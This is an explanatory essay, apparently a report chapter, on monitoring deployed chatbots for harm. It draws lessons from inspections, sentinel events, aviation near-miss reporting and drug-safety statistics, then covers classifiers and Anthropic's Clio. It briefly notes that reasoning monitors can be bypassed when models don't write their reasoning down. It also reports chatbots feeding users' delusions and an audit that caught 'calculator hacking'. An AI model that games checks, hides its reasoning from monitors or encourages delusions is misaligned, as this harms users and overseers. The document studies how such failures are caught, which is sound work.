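It is hard to tell whether safety inspections reduce injuries. Inspectors often go where an accident has just happened, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injuries also usually fall after a spike, with or without an inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided both problems because California's regulator had chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that had been eligible but not chosen, matching them by industry,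 region and number of employees.

The inspection study counted injuries from compensation claims because companies' own injury logs would have been misleading. Levine explained in 2012 testimony to Congress that inspectors often tell companies to keep better records, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor records, and the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled. An AI company that makes it easier to complain will probably see complaints rise too. A regulator that treats the rise as evidence of a worse product will discourage other companies from making complaints easier.

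In the California study, inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The fall in injuries seemed to last for at least five years, and the researchers found no evidence that inspections harmed jobs, sales or companies' survival.

A larger study of federal inspections gave a weaker first result. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes how the same researchers followed 13,251 hazardous workplaces that OSHA had entered in a lottery between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen reduced injuries that led to time off work by 3%, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). This understates the effect of a visit, since inspectors never reached about 20% of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of the others within three years. In *Improving Regulatory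 Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, and that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where it expected inspections to help most.

These studies are good evidence that inspections reduce injuries in dangerous workplaces, but they offer less support for inspecting software. The California inspectors visited physical sites and enforced existing regulations, and the study did not test whether they discovered hazards that the regulations had missed. A guard on a saw may stay there for years, which could help explain why the benefit lasted, but a developer may replace an inspected model within months. An inspector would also learn little about a chatbot by visiting its developer's office. They would need to read its conversations and the complaints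 about it, and talk to the people who handle those complaints.

The study design may be easier to borrow. There are too few large developers to compare two groups of 409, but thousands of hospitals and schools use generative models. A regulator could audit a random sample of them and later compare their outcomes with those that were not audited, using records that the audit itself would not change.

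### Protecting people who speak up

The Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers from punishing workers who report hazards. But a worker who suffers retaliation has only 30 days to complain to OSHA and cannot sue the employer under that part of the act.

Employees of AI companies are the closest counterpart to these workers because they see internal tests, usage records and decisions that outsiders don't. But an engineer who complains about a chatbot has as much to lose as a factory worker who complains about a dangerous machine, and less to gain, because the engineer is usually protecting strangers. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after Vox reported on them.

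Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear protection for whistleblowers as a way to learn what companies do not disclose. A California law passed in 2025 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It mainly covers reports of catastrophic dangers, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Delusional spirals would be hard to report under this law because the harm occurs in thousands of separate conversations. An employee who noticed them might have to rely on general employment law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct.

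People outside the developer have different difficulties reporting harms. Moderators often work for contractors and may not know whom to tell at the company whose model they are checking. A teacher may notice that several pupils have become attached to the same chatbot, but the school didn't make it, and workplace law deals with dangers to the teacher rather than the pupils. A therapist may hear about the same chatbot from many patients but must keep what they say confidential. These people would need an authority that accepts reports about other organizations' products, and rules on what they may disclose.

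### The popcorn factory and the sentinel event

In May 2000, an occupational medicine doctor told Missouri's health department about eight people with severe lung disease who had all worked at the same microwave-popcorn factory. Four were on waiting lists for a lung transplant. Their illness resembled bronchiolitis obliterans, a rare disease that irreversibly damages the small airways.

A sentinel event is a single case unusual enough to justify an investigation. Doctors normally saw bronchiolitis obliterans in people who had inhaled a toxic chemical in a large spill. The popcorn workers were between 29 and 53 years old and three had never smoked, so any one of them could have prompted a doctor to ask what they had been breathing, but that did not happen for years. *Bronchiolitis Obliterans Syndrome in Popcorn Plant Workers* dates the earliest symptoms to 1992. Health officials did not at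 first connect the illnesses with the job, and a lawyer knew about the cases before a doctor reported them, according to FoodNavigator's *Flavour production* (2002).

Once the state had the report, the investigation moved quickly. The CDC's *Fixed Obstructive Lung Disease in Workers at a Microwave Popcorn Factory* explains how officials sorted former workers by their distance from a heated tank in which staff mixed oil, salt and butter flavouring:

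| Job | Former workers (estimate) | Reported cases | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing ingredients at the tank | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Packaging, 5–30 metres away | 276 | 4 | 1% |
| Elsewhere in the factory | 136 | 0 | 0% |

The pattern suggested that the tank was the source, but investigators found no known toxin that could explain the disease. The CDC advised mixers and packagers to wear respirators anyway. That November, a team from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which is part of the CDC, tested 117 current workers. They had obstructed airways at 3.3 times the expected rate, and those who had never smoked had them at 10.8 times the national rate. The air contained about 100 volatile chemicals. The team used one of them, the butter flavouring diacetyl, as a marker of exposure, and found that workers with more cumulative exposure had worse lungs. The CDC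 recommended improving ventilation and isolating the sources of the vapour, and exposures later fell by several orders of magnitude.

A routine inspection might well have missed the problem, because dust in the factory was below OSHA's limits and OSHA had no limit for diacetyl. The FDA had considered whether flavourings were safe to eat, but a flavouring that is safe to eat may not be safe to breathe in all day. Similarly, tests of a chatbot's single replies can miss harms that emerge over long conversations.

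NIOSH carries out such investigations through its free Health Hazard Evaluation programme, which accepts requests from employees, employers and unions. An employee usually needs two coworkers to join the request, and NIOSH will keep their names from the employer. The programme is small, with 14 site visits and emergency deployments in 2025, according to NIOSH (2026). The agency treats requests from former employees, customers, tenants and relatives as invalid. All eight popcorn patients had left the factory, so none of them could have made a valid request under these rules. The state health department asked for help instead.

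An equivalent service for AI would have to accept requests from customers and relatives, whom NIOSH turns away, because chatbot users are customers and a relative is often the first to notice that something is wrong. The service would also need the power to obtain usage records. In Missouri, investigators could estimate how many people had worked at each distance from the tank, but only a chatbot's developer can sort users by how many hours they spend talking to it or whether its replies draw on earlier conversations.

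Sentinel events are also harder to recognise among so many users. If psychosis begins in about 25 of every 100,000 people a year, then about 25,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would develop it each year even if the chatbot were harmless. One case is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused harm. The evidence is stronger if the conversation shows the model encouraging a delusion step by step, because a transcript, unlike a lung test, can show how the harm may have come about. A therapist who suspects a chatbot could start by asking whether the patient would share the conversation.

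### Texas City: a good injury rate and a failing plant

Even a complete injury log can misrepresent how dangerous a workplace is. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a processing unit. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The refinery's low rate of personal injuries had reassured BP. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, concluded in 2007 that this rate had misled managers about the refinery's safety. Most personal injuries come from slips, falls, trapped fingers and similar accidents, which a company can reduce with training and better boots. Process safety means keeping hazardous material under control, and it depends on working gauges, alarms and valves. A site can reduce personal injuries while its process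 safety gets worse.

Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which measure the condition of the protections against it. Texas City had plenty of leading indicators before the explosion. The tower's liquid had risen too high during most earlier start-ups, and the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, but the company had not effectively investigated these events. On the day of the explosion, one gauge gave a false reading and a high-level alarm failed to sound.

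For a generative model, lagging indicators include confirmed injuries, lawsuits and complaints. A leading indicator might be the share of long conversations in which the model endorses a delusion, or the share of planted test cases that the company's monitors miss. Developers could easily repeat BP's mistake. Rude replies and mild policy breaches are common and easy to count, so a company could report steady improvement in both while nobody reads the long conversations where the worst harm occurs.

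The comparison is weaker for choosing what to measure. Refinery engineers understand the physics that makes an overfull tower dangerous. Nobody understands as well which chatbot behaviours lead to psychiatric illness, and for a novel harm nobody has chosen a behaviour to watch. However, some leading indicators measure the monitoring itself, so they can be used without knowing the harm. A developer can track how many complaints are still unread after a week, how many alerts nobody reviewed, and whether its software can still open the files that deployers send. A file check like this would have alerted NHTSA to the General Motors reports that the agency's software could not read.

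### Reporting what almost happened

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

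The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over them, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it. Experienced analysts read the reports and may telephone the sender for details. They then remove anything that could identify the sender and return the part of the form with the sender's name as proof of filing. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards and puts many of the anonymised reports in a public database.

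The FAA rewards people for reporting. If it finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend their licence, provided that:

- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

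A finding that the pilot broke a rule can still stay on the pilot's record. The FAA can't use the report as evidence unless it involves an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports on with the names attached. Keeping the system separate from enforcement gives the FAA information it would otherwise never receive, but it also means some mistakes go unpunished. As with voluntary reports about medicines, the number of reports can't show how common a problem is.

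*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that no widely adopted system of this kind exists for AI. Public databases of AI incidents accept reports but cannot offer immunity, and AI laws mostly define incidents by harm that has already occurred. Yet people notice many problems that software misses. The paper cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

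Professionals who use AI models at work are the best candidates for an AI near-miss reporting scheme. A nurse who catches a wrong dose in an AI-written summary has seen a near miss, and so has a teacher who spots dangerous advice before a pupil follows it. Nurses and many therapists hold licences, so their licensing boards could promise not to punish those who report, much as the FAA does for pilots. Engineers at AI companies usually have no licence to lose. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator's promise would not protect them from either. They would need legal protection from their employers and a body like NASA that could receive internal details without publishing them.

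Users at home could also report near misses, but only if they recognise them. The United crew learned how close they had come to the ground, but someone who stops talking to a chatbot a week before they would have developed a delusion may never learn that they were at risk.

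## How many cases it takes to raise an alarm

Twelve complaints about the same odd behaviour are probably a lot if the product has a few thousand users and normally draws one such complaint a month. They may mean very little if it has 100 million users and a newspaper wrote about the behaviour last week. Statisticians have developed methods for judging similar counts for factories, hospitals and medicines. Most of these methods suit generative models well enough, though the data they need are harder to get.

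### Finding a rare harm at all

If a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of finding at least one case among n randomly chosen conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that none of them contains it. Take an illustrative harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A reviewer needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a single case. A million conversations would almost certainly include one.

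The formula also limits how high the true rate could be when reviewers find no cases. If they read n conversations and find none, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After 30,000 conversations without a case, the rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, or 10,000 cases a day on a product with 100 million daily conversations. The rule applies only to cases that reviewers would recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads "no events" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many people they studied and for how long.

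A single odd conversation seldom convinces anyone, so a realistic audit needs to find several cases. In their study of OpenAI's models, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. For the audit to have a 95% chance of finding them all, each kind must occur in at least 0.00286% of replies, or one in 35,000, which would put 20 cases of each in the sample on average. The average must be well above ten because a behaviour expected to appear ten times will often appear only seven or eight times. A 95% chance of seeing one case of one kind would require a rate about a seventh as high.

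The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. This is reassuring about common faults, but at an illustrative 100 million replies a day, a behaviour slightly below the threshold would occur about 2,800 times. The assumption that the audit catches everything that appears ten times is also optimistic, because the main evidence for it is that the method would have found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

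These calculations treat conversations as independent, but they often aren't. Some harms depend heavily on the person, so 300,000 conversations from 3,000 heavy users reveal much less about those harms than the same number from 300,000 people. A sample of heavy users may include forty conversations about one person's delusion, or none from anyone with a delusion.

Researchers can also estimate risk from conversations in which nothing went wrong. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that produced a safe reply might produce a harmful one once in a thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this probability for each prompt in a test set. If prompt i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few unusually risky prompts often account for most of it. The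 researchers therefore measure how the highest probabilities rise as the test set grows, and extrapolate to a much larger deployment.

Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to tell a daily failure from a yearly one. But the method extrapolates from only the ten highest probabilities, so an unlucky sample can skew the forecast. Someone also has to specify the behaviour first, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, so the method can't forecast a harm that nobody has identified yet.

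### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

No team can read hundreds of thousands of conversations for every harm it worries about, so developers use detectors, which are often language models themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 in every million messages show a certain harm, which is about the rate OpenAI has estimated for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector finds 90% of these cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other messages. It produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones:

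90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

About eleven flags in twelve are wrong, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless messages, because there are 10,000 harmless messages for each harmful one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss more real cases.

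A second review helps considerably. Suppose a reviewer reads all 1,090 flagged messages and confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones.

| Per million messages | Real cases found | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Detector and second review | 81 | 50 | 62% |

Adding a second review means missing nine more cases and reading 1,090 messages. For a product with a billion messages a day, the second reviewer would have to read 1.09 million of them daily, so it would usually have to be another model too.

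The improvement also depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If 300 of the false flags come from people writing fiction, and both models mistake fiction for real distress, about 335 false flags remain after the second review and only 20% of the confirmed flags are right. Human reviewers would help with fiction, but OpenAI found that clinicians judging ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

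False flags also hide changes in the rate of harm. If the harm in this example doubled to 200 cases per million, the detector's flags would rise only 8%, from 1,090 to 1,180. If the harm stayed the same but a small revision to the detector raised its false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flags would nearly double. A manager looking at a chart of flags would worry more about the revision than about the real increase in harm. After the second review, a doubling of the harm would raise confirmed flags from 131 to 212, which is much easier to notice.

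Analysts can subtract the expected number of false flags only if they know the detector's false-positive rate very precisely. If their estimate is off by a hundredth of a percentage point, the count is off by about 100 messages per million, which is as many as there are harmful messages. Missed cases are even harder to measure. The ten that the detector overlooked are scattered among almost a million unflagged messages, so by the rule of three someone would have to read about 300,000 of them for a good chance of finding one.

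### Noticing that a rate has changed

Many harms occur at a normal rate. For example, people in crisis write to chatbots every week, and some of those conversations go badly with any model. Monitors therefore need to check whether the number of cases has risen by more than chance would explain. Waiting for one terrible week can delay the alarm, since three fairly bad weeks in a row may be stronger evidence of a rise.

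The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from week to week. The analyst chooses a, the number of cases to expect in a normal week, and b, a higher number that would call for action. After a week with x cases, the analyst updates a score S, which starts at zero:

S = max(0, S + x ln(b/a) − (b − a))

The amount added to S each week is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of seeing x cases if the true average were b and the probability if it were a. A high count raises S and a low count lowers it. S is never allowed to fall below zero, because otherwise a quiet year could make it so negative that a new harm would go unnoticed until enough cases had brought it back up.

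Suppose a is 5 and b is 10. A normal week with five cases lowers the score by about 1.5, unless it is already near zero. If the harm doubles and ten cases arrive each week, the score rises by about 1.9 a week, starting from zero and reaching 1.9, 3.9 and then 5.8. With an alarm threshold of 4, the alarm comes in week three. Real counts vary, so it might also come in week two or week five.

A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm and more false ones. For this kind of score, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e^h weeks, where h is the threshold:

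| Threshold | Alarm, if ten cases arrive every week | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Week 2 | At least 7 weeks |
| 4 | Week 3 | At least 55 weeks |
| 6 | Week 4 | At least 403 weeks |

The actual waits are usually longer than these minimums. Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 makes false alarms much rarer but adds a week to the wait. If each case is a person in hospital, that week means five more people in hospital than usual, while a false alarm may take up a few days of an investigator's time. Low thresholds make sense for grave harms, provided that somebody has time to investigate the alarms.

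The choice of b also affects how quickly the alarm responds to increases of different sizes. With these settings, the score rises only in weeks with more than 7.2 cases. If the average rises from five to seven, a 40% increase, the score falls in most weeks and the alarm may take a very long time. To detect small increases, an analyst has to set b closer to a and accept a slower response to large ones.

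All of this assumes a reliable value for a. In *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) simulated the test with the normal level estimated from a short history. The ordinary version had a 40% to 60% chance of raising false alarms more often than intended. To correct this, they set the threshold using a cautious upper estimate of the normal level. If the history contains no cases, that estimate is about 3 divided by the number of periods, which is the rule of three again.

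They then tested both versions on past records of travellers who had caught chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in 86 countries. They used three years of records to set each country's normal level and ran the tests on the following seven years. The ordinary test raised 26 alarms. Published accounts confirmed 14 of them as outbreaks, and the researchers counted the other 12 as false. The cautious version raised ten alarms, of which nine were right, so it avoided 11 false alarms but found five fewer outbreaks. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A false travel warning can ruin a country's tourist season, whereas a false alarm about a chatbot may only take up an afternoon of reading transcripts.

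A chatbot seldom has three years of stable history. A model released last month has four weeks of data, and the next update may change its normal level. Detectors also need recalibration when the model changes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a study of monitoring for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, swapped in a smaller model during a test. Calibrating on fresh data kept the miss rate at 9.9%, just within the 10% target, but with the old model's calibration it rose to 16.4%.

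The expected count also has to change with the amount of use. If a product's traffic doubles, five cases a week become ten without any conversation becoming more dangerous, and the test above raises an alarm in week three. Heidema and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own work, because their data don't show whether infection or travel increased. A developer can avoid this problem by recalculating a and b each week from the number of conversations. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a version that hospitals can update after every patient. Each bad outcome adds to the score, each good one subtracts a little, and the amounts depend on that patient's expected risk. A chatbot developer could use this version to set a higher expected rate of bad outcomes for conversations that begin with someone in distress.

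Late reports can hide a real rise in cases. If only 40% of cases are reported within a week, ten real cases look like four, which is below the normal five. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in a public database. Epidemiologists correct for late reports by using past delays to estimate how many recent cases have yet to be reported. With delays of half a year, that estimate would be mostly guesswork for recent months.

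### Reports without a denominator

People outside the developer often have only a pile of reports, with no count of conversations. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the size of such a pile mixes together three quantities:

number of reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that people report

If use grows by half in a year, people become twice as likely to report harm, and each use becomes 20% safer, reports still rise by a factor of 1.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 2.4. It can also be unclear how many cases a report represents. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But three of the twelve described safety tests and another three combined the experiences of many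 people, so the estimated number of cases for 2025 ranged from about 10,000 to 110,000.

Drug regulators have long had this problem, and one of their solutions is to compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, compares the share of a product's reports that mention a particular harm with the same share for other products. Here is an illustrative table for severe sleep loss:

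| | Severe sleep loss | Any other problem | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Other chatbots | 60 | 5,940 | 6,000 |

PRR = (30 / 1,000) / (60 / 6,000) = 3% / 1% = 3

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, counted a combination as a signal if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. It is about 25 here, so Chatbot A easily qualifies.

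Evans and colleagues tried their rule on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the United Kingdom, and it produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, which shows that the method picks up real harms. Another 13% were probably symptoms of the illness being treated. The remaining 17% needed further evaluation. These were about 80 possible new side effects, few enough for experts to read the individual reports.

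A PRR of 3 does not mean that Chatbot A triples the risk of sleep loss. The PRR would still be 3 if A had 100 million users and all the other chatbots together had 10 million, but A's users would then be 20 times less likely to report sleep loss than users of the others. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) reviews comparisons of such ratios with measured risks and describes the correlation as moderate to weak. It recommends using the ratio as a first screen, followed by a clinical review of the reports.

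Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose a newspaper reports that Chatbot A keeps people awake, and 40 users who had lost sleep but not reported it now do so. A then has 70 sleep-loss reports out of 1,040, and its PRR jumps to 6.7 although no more users have lost sleep. If the story is instead about a privacy breach at A and prompts 1,000 reports about the breach, sleep loss falls to 30 of 2,000 reports. The PRR drops to 1.5 and the signal disappears. The signal would also disappear if a story about a rival chatbot prompted 120 extra reports of sleep loss about the rival. Lawsuits, social media and regulators' announcements can also change what people report, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*.

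Analysts can limit the damage by tracking the ratio over time and asking when each event happened. If most of the new reports describe events from before the article, the article probably explains the jump. Those reports are still worth reading, because someone who recognised what had happened to them only after seeing the article may be describing a real harm.

A more basic difficulty for AI is choosing what to compare a product with. If every chatbot disrupts sleep to the same degree, each has a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of about 1 and none triggers an alarm. This could happen with delusional spirals if most models tend to agree with users. A similar problem arises when one product accounts for a large share of the reports in the database. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, one drug accounted for 51.3% of the reports in the comparison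 group. Using that drug as the explicit comparator amplified the signals for the other drugs 4.8-fold. A database of AI harms would therefore need to include reports about products that are unlikely to share the fault, such as search engines.

### Testing many harms, many times

A monitoring team will want to check hundreds of harms across several products, languages and age groups. With 1,000 combinations and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, it should expect about 50 false alarms even if nothing is wrong. The standard protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests.

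Correcting for many tests makes harms much harder to detect when cases are few. Suppose that each combination normally produces five cases a week. For a single test, an alarm threshold of ten cases in a week keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%. With 1,000 tests, the threshold must rise to 17 to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. If one of the harms doubles to an average of ten cases a week, the single test has a 54% chance of detecting the increase in any given week, while the corrected test has a 3% chance. A team that divides its allowance for false alarms equally among all harms will therefore be slow to detect any of them. It could give most of that allowance to the gravest harms, or set a lower threshold and have people check the results, as Evans and colleagues did.

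Someone has to check each alarm. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for follow-up of 56 suspected drug side effects that researchers had published after screening databases of reports. They found no study confirming any of them. In nearly every case nobody seemed to have tried, so doctors couldn't know which of the 56 were real. Anyone with an online calculator can run hundreds of screening comparisons in a short time, Loke and colleagues note, but investigating even one result takes far longer.

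Testing repeatedly for the same harm has a similar effect. A team that runs a fresh test each week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%, chance of at least one false alarm in a year. One remedy is to make later tests stricter, so that the chances add up to no more than 5% however long the monitoring lasts. For example, the team could set the false-alarm chance of test number k at 5% divided by k(k + 1), which gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.8% for the second and 0.05% for the tenth. The drawback is that the tests are extremely strict by the second year, so a harm that begins then is harder to detect.

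Other methods are "anytime-valid", which means that analysts can check the data as often as they like without exceeding the limit on false alarms. One version multiplies the weekly evidence together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. If nothing is wrong, the product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that level. In the earlier example, where five cases a week are normal and ten are worrying, a week with ten cases multiplies the product by 6.9, so two such weeks at the start would be enough to raise an alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) reports tests of several monitors of this general kind on simulated systems. In all 148 cases with nothing to detect, false alarms stayed below the set limit.

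Each normal week divides the evidence by 4.6. After ten normal weeks, it would take ten bad ones to raise the alarm. CUSUM avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero, which also means it will eventually raise a false alarm. A team that monitors a product for years probably has to accept a known frequency of false alarms, because limiting the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5% would make detection too slow.

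### Small groups and slow harms

A large total can hide a sharp rise in harm to a small group. Suppose a product has 500 cases of some harm in a normal week, five of them among the 1% of its users who are under 16. An update then makes the harm ten times as common in that age group. Cases among the under-16s rise from five to 50, but the total rises only from 500 to 545, which is near the limit of normal chance variation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) makes the same point about medicines, where an average over all patients can mask a danger to some of them.

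Reviewers can also read far fewer conversations if they know which group is at risk. Suppose a harm occurs in one of every 1,000 conversations with members of a group that accounts for 1% of use. A reviewer who samples from all users needs 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a case, while one who can sample from the group needs 3,000. But developers often don't know which users are under 16, let alone which have a history of psychosis. Each further division of the data also adds another test to run.

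Harms that grow slowly are even harder to detect, partly because of how teams calculate what is normal. If a harm grows by 2% a week, it doubles in 35 weeks. A team that takes its baseline from the previous eight weeks will always find the current week only about 9% above that baseline, and may never raise an alarm. A fixed baseline from before the release would reveal the growth, as long as the team also adjusts for changes in use and in the detector.

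Some harms also take time to develop, and having more users doesn't make up for a shorter period of observation. A hundred million people using a chatbot for one week add up to 1.9 million years of use, the same as 1.9 million people using it for a year. The two are about equally informative about a harm that can occur in any conversation, such as a dangerous answer about medicine, and the larger group provides the evidence 51 weeks sooner. But the single week would include no cases of a harm that appears only after months of use.

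To put this in a formula, suppose N people start using a product together, the harm cannot appear before L weeks of use, and after that it affects a fraction r of them each week. After T weeks, the expected number of cases is

N × r × (T − L), or zero if T is less than L

If a harm takes 26 weeks of use to appear and then affects one in a million users a week, a system with 100 million users will have no cases after four weeks and 400 after 30. With twice as many users, there would be 800 cases after 30 weeks but still none after four. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, or the gradual loss of a skill, might well follow this pattern.

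A team can detect a slow harm sooner if some people have already used similar products for a long time. Comparing them with newer users may reveal the harm within weeks, although long-term users differ from newcomers in other ways, and people the product harmed may have stopped using it. The comparison requires records that follow each person from one model to the next, because a developer that replaces its model every three months will never have six months of data on any single version.

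## What developers can learn from usage records

A company that runs its own chatbot can search the stored conversations for harm without waiting for complaints. Many users would object if staff read much of what they write, so developers leave most of the reading to software, which passes a small share of the conversations to human reviewers.

### How a conversation moves through monitoring

Suppose a user spends three weeks telling a chatbot about a law of physics they believe they have discovered. A small, fast classifier scores each message or reply for known problems. When a score is high, a slower, more capable model reads the exchange in context, because most flags for a rare harm are false. Both checks can affect the conversation while it is still going on. OpenAI, for example, directs users to crisis hotlines and moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model.

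Weeks later, a periodic analysis may include the conversation. Software sorts a large sample of stored records and looks for patterns, and human investigators then examine the ones that look worst or strangest. They can ban accounts, ask for changes to the model, or write a new rule for the classifier.

The classifier and the second reading find only harms that somebody has already defined. If nobody has written a rule about grandiose discoveries, neither will flag the user's conversation, and the periodic analysis will be the first chance to notice the problem.

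Danger can also build up across conversations that look harmless one at a time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which a model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes cover only those dangers, so they would probably not help the user with the law of physics.

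Monitors that read a model's written reasoning face a further problem, because newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

### Clio: grouping conversations that nobody has read

The best-documented tool for periodic analysis comes from Anthropic. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe software that sorts conversations into groups and shows analysts only a description of each group. It works in six steps:

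1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. The software also records simple facts, such as the number of messages.
2. The software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
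4. A larger model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary.
5. Another model checks the summaries for private details, and the software removes any group that fails.
6. The software arranges thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings, so an analyst can start at "writing" and work down to formulaic articles for search engines.

To test Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 synthetic transcripts on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

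Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to analyze a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Web and mobile app development accounted for more than 10% of them. Smaller groups included people interpreting their dreams and people who had Claude run a tabletop role-playing game. Clio also revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Anthropic banned the accounts. Near-identical requests from many accounts stand out as a group, even though a single request for a web article looks ordinary.

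Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. A classifier is missing cases if it flags few of the requests in a group of harmful requests, and it is too sensitive if it flags many in a harmless group.

The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also makes rare harms harder to find. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations. In a sample of 250,000, a harm must occur in at least one conversation in 5,000 to form its own group, even if the software puts every case together. To find a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, an analyst would need a sample of about five million, which would cost roughly $2,400 at Anthropic's rate.

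A new harm may not look like a single topic in usage records. Conversations that feed a user's delusions can start from physics, religion or a business plan, so grouping by topic would scatter them among ordinary conversations. Grouping them by how the assistant responded to the user's claims might bring them together, but someone would have to think of doing that.

### What has changed since Clio

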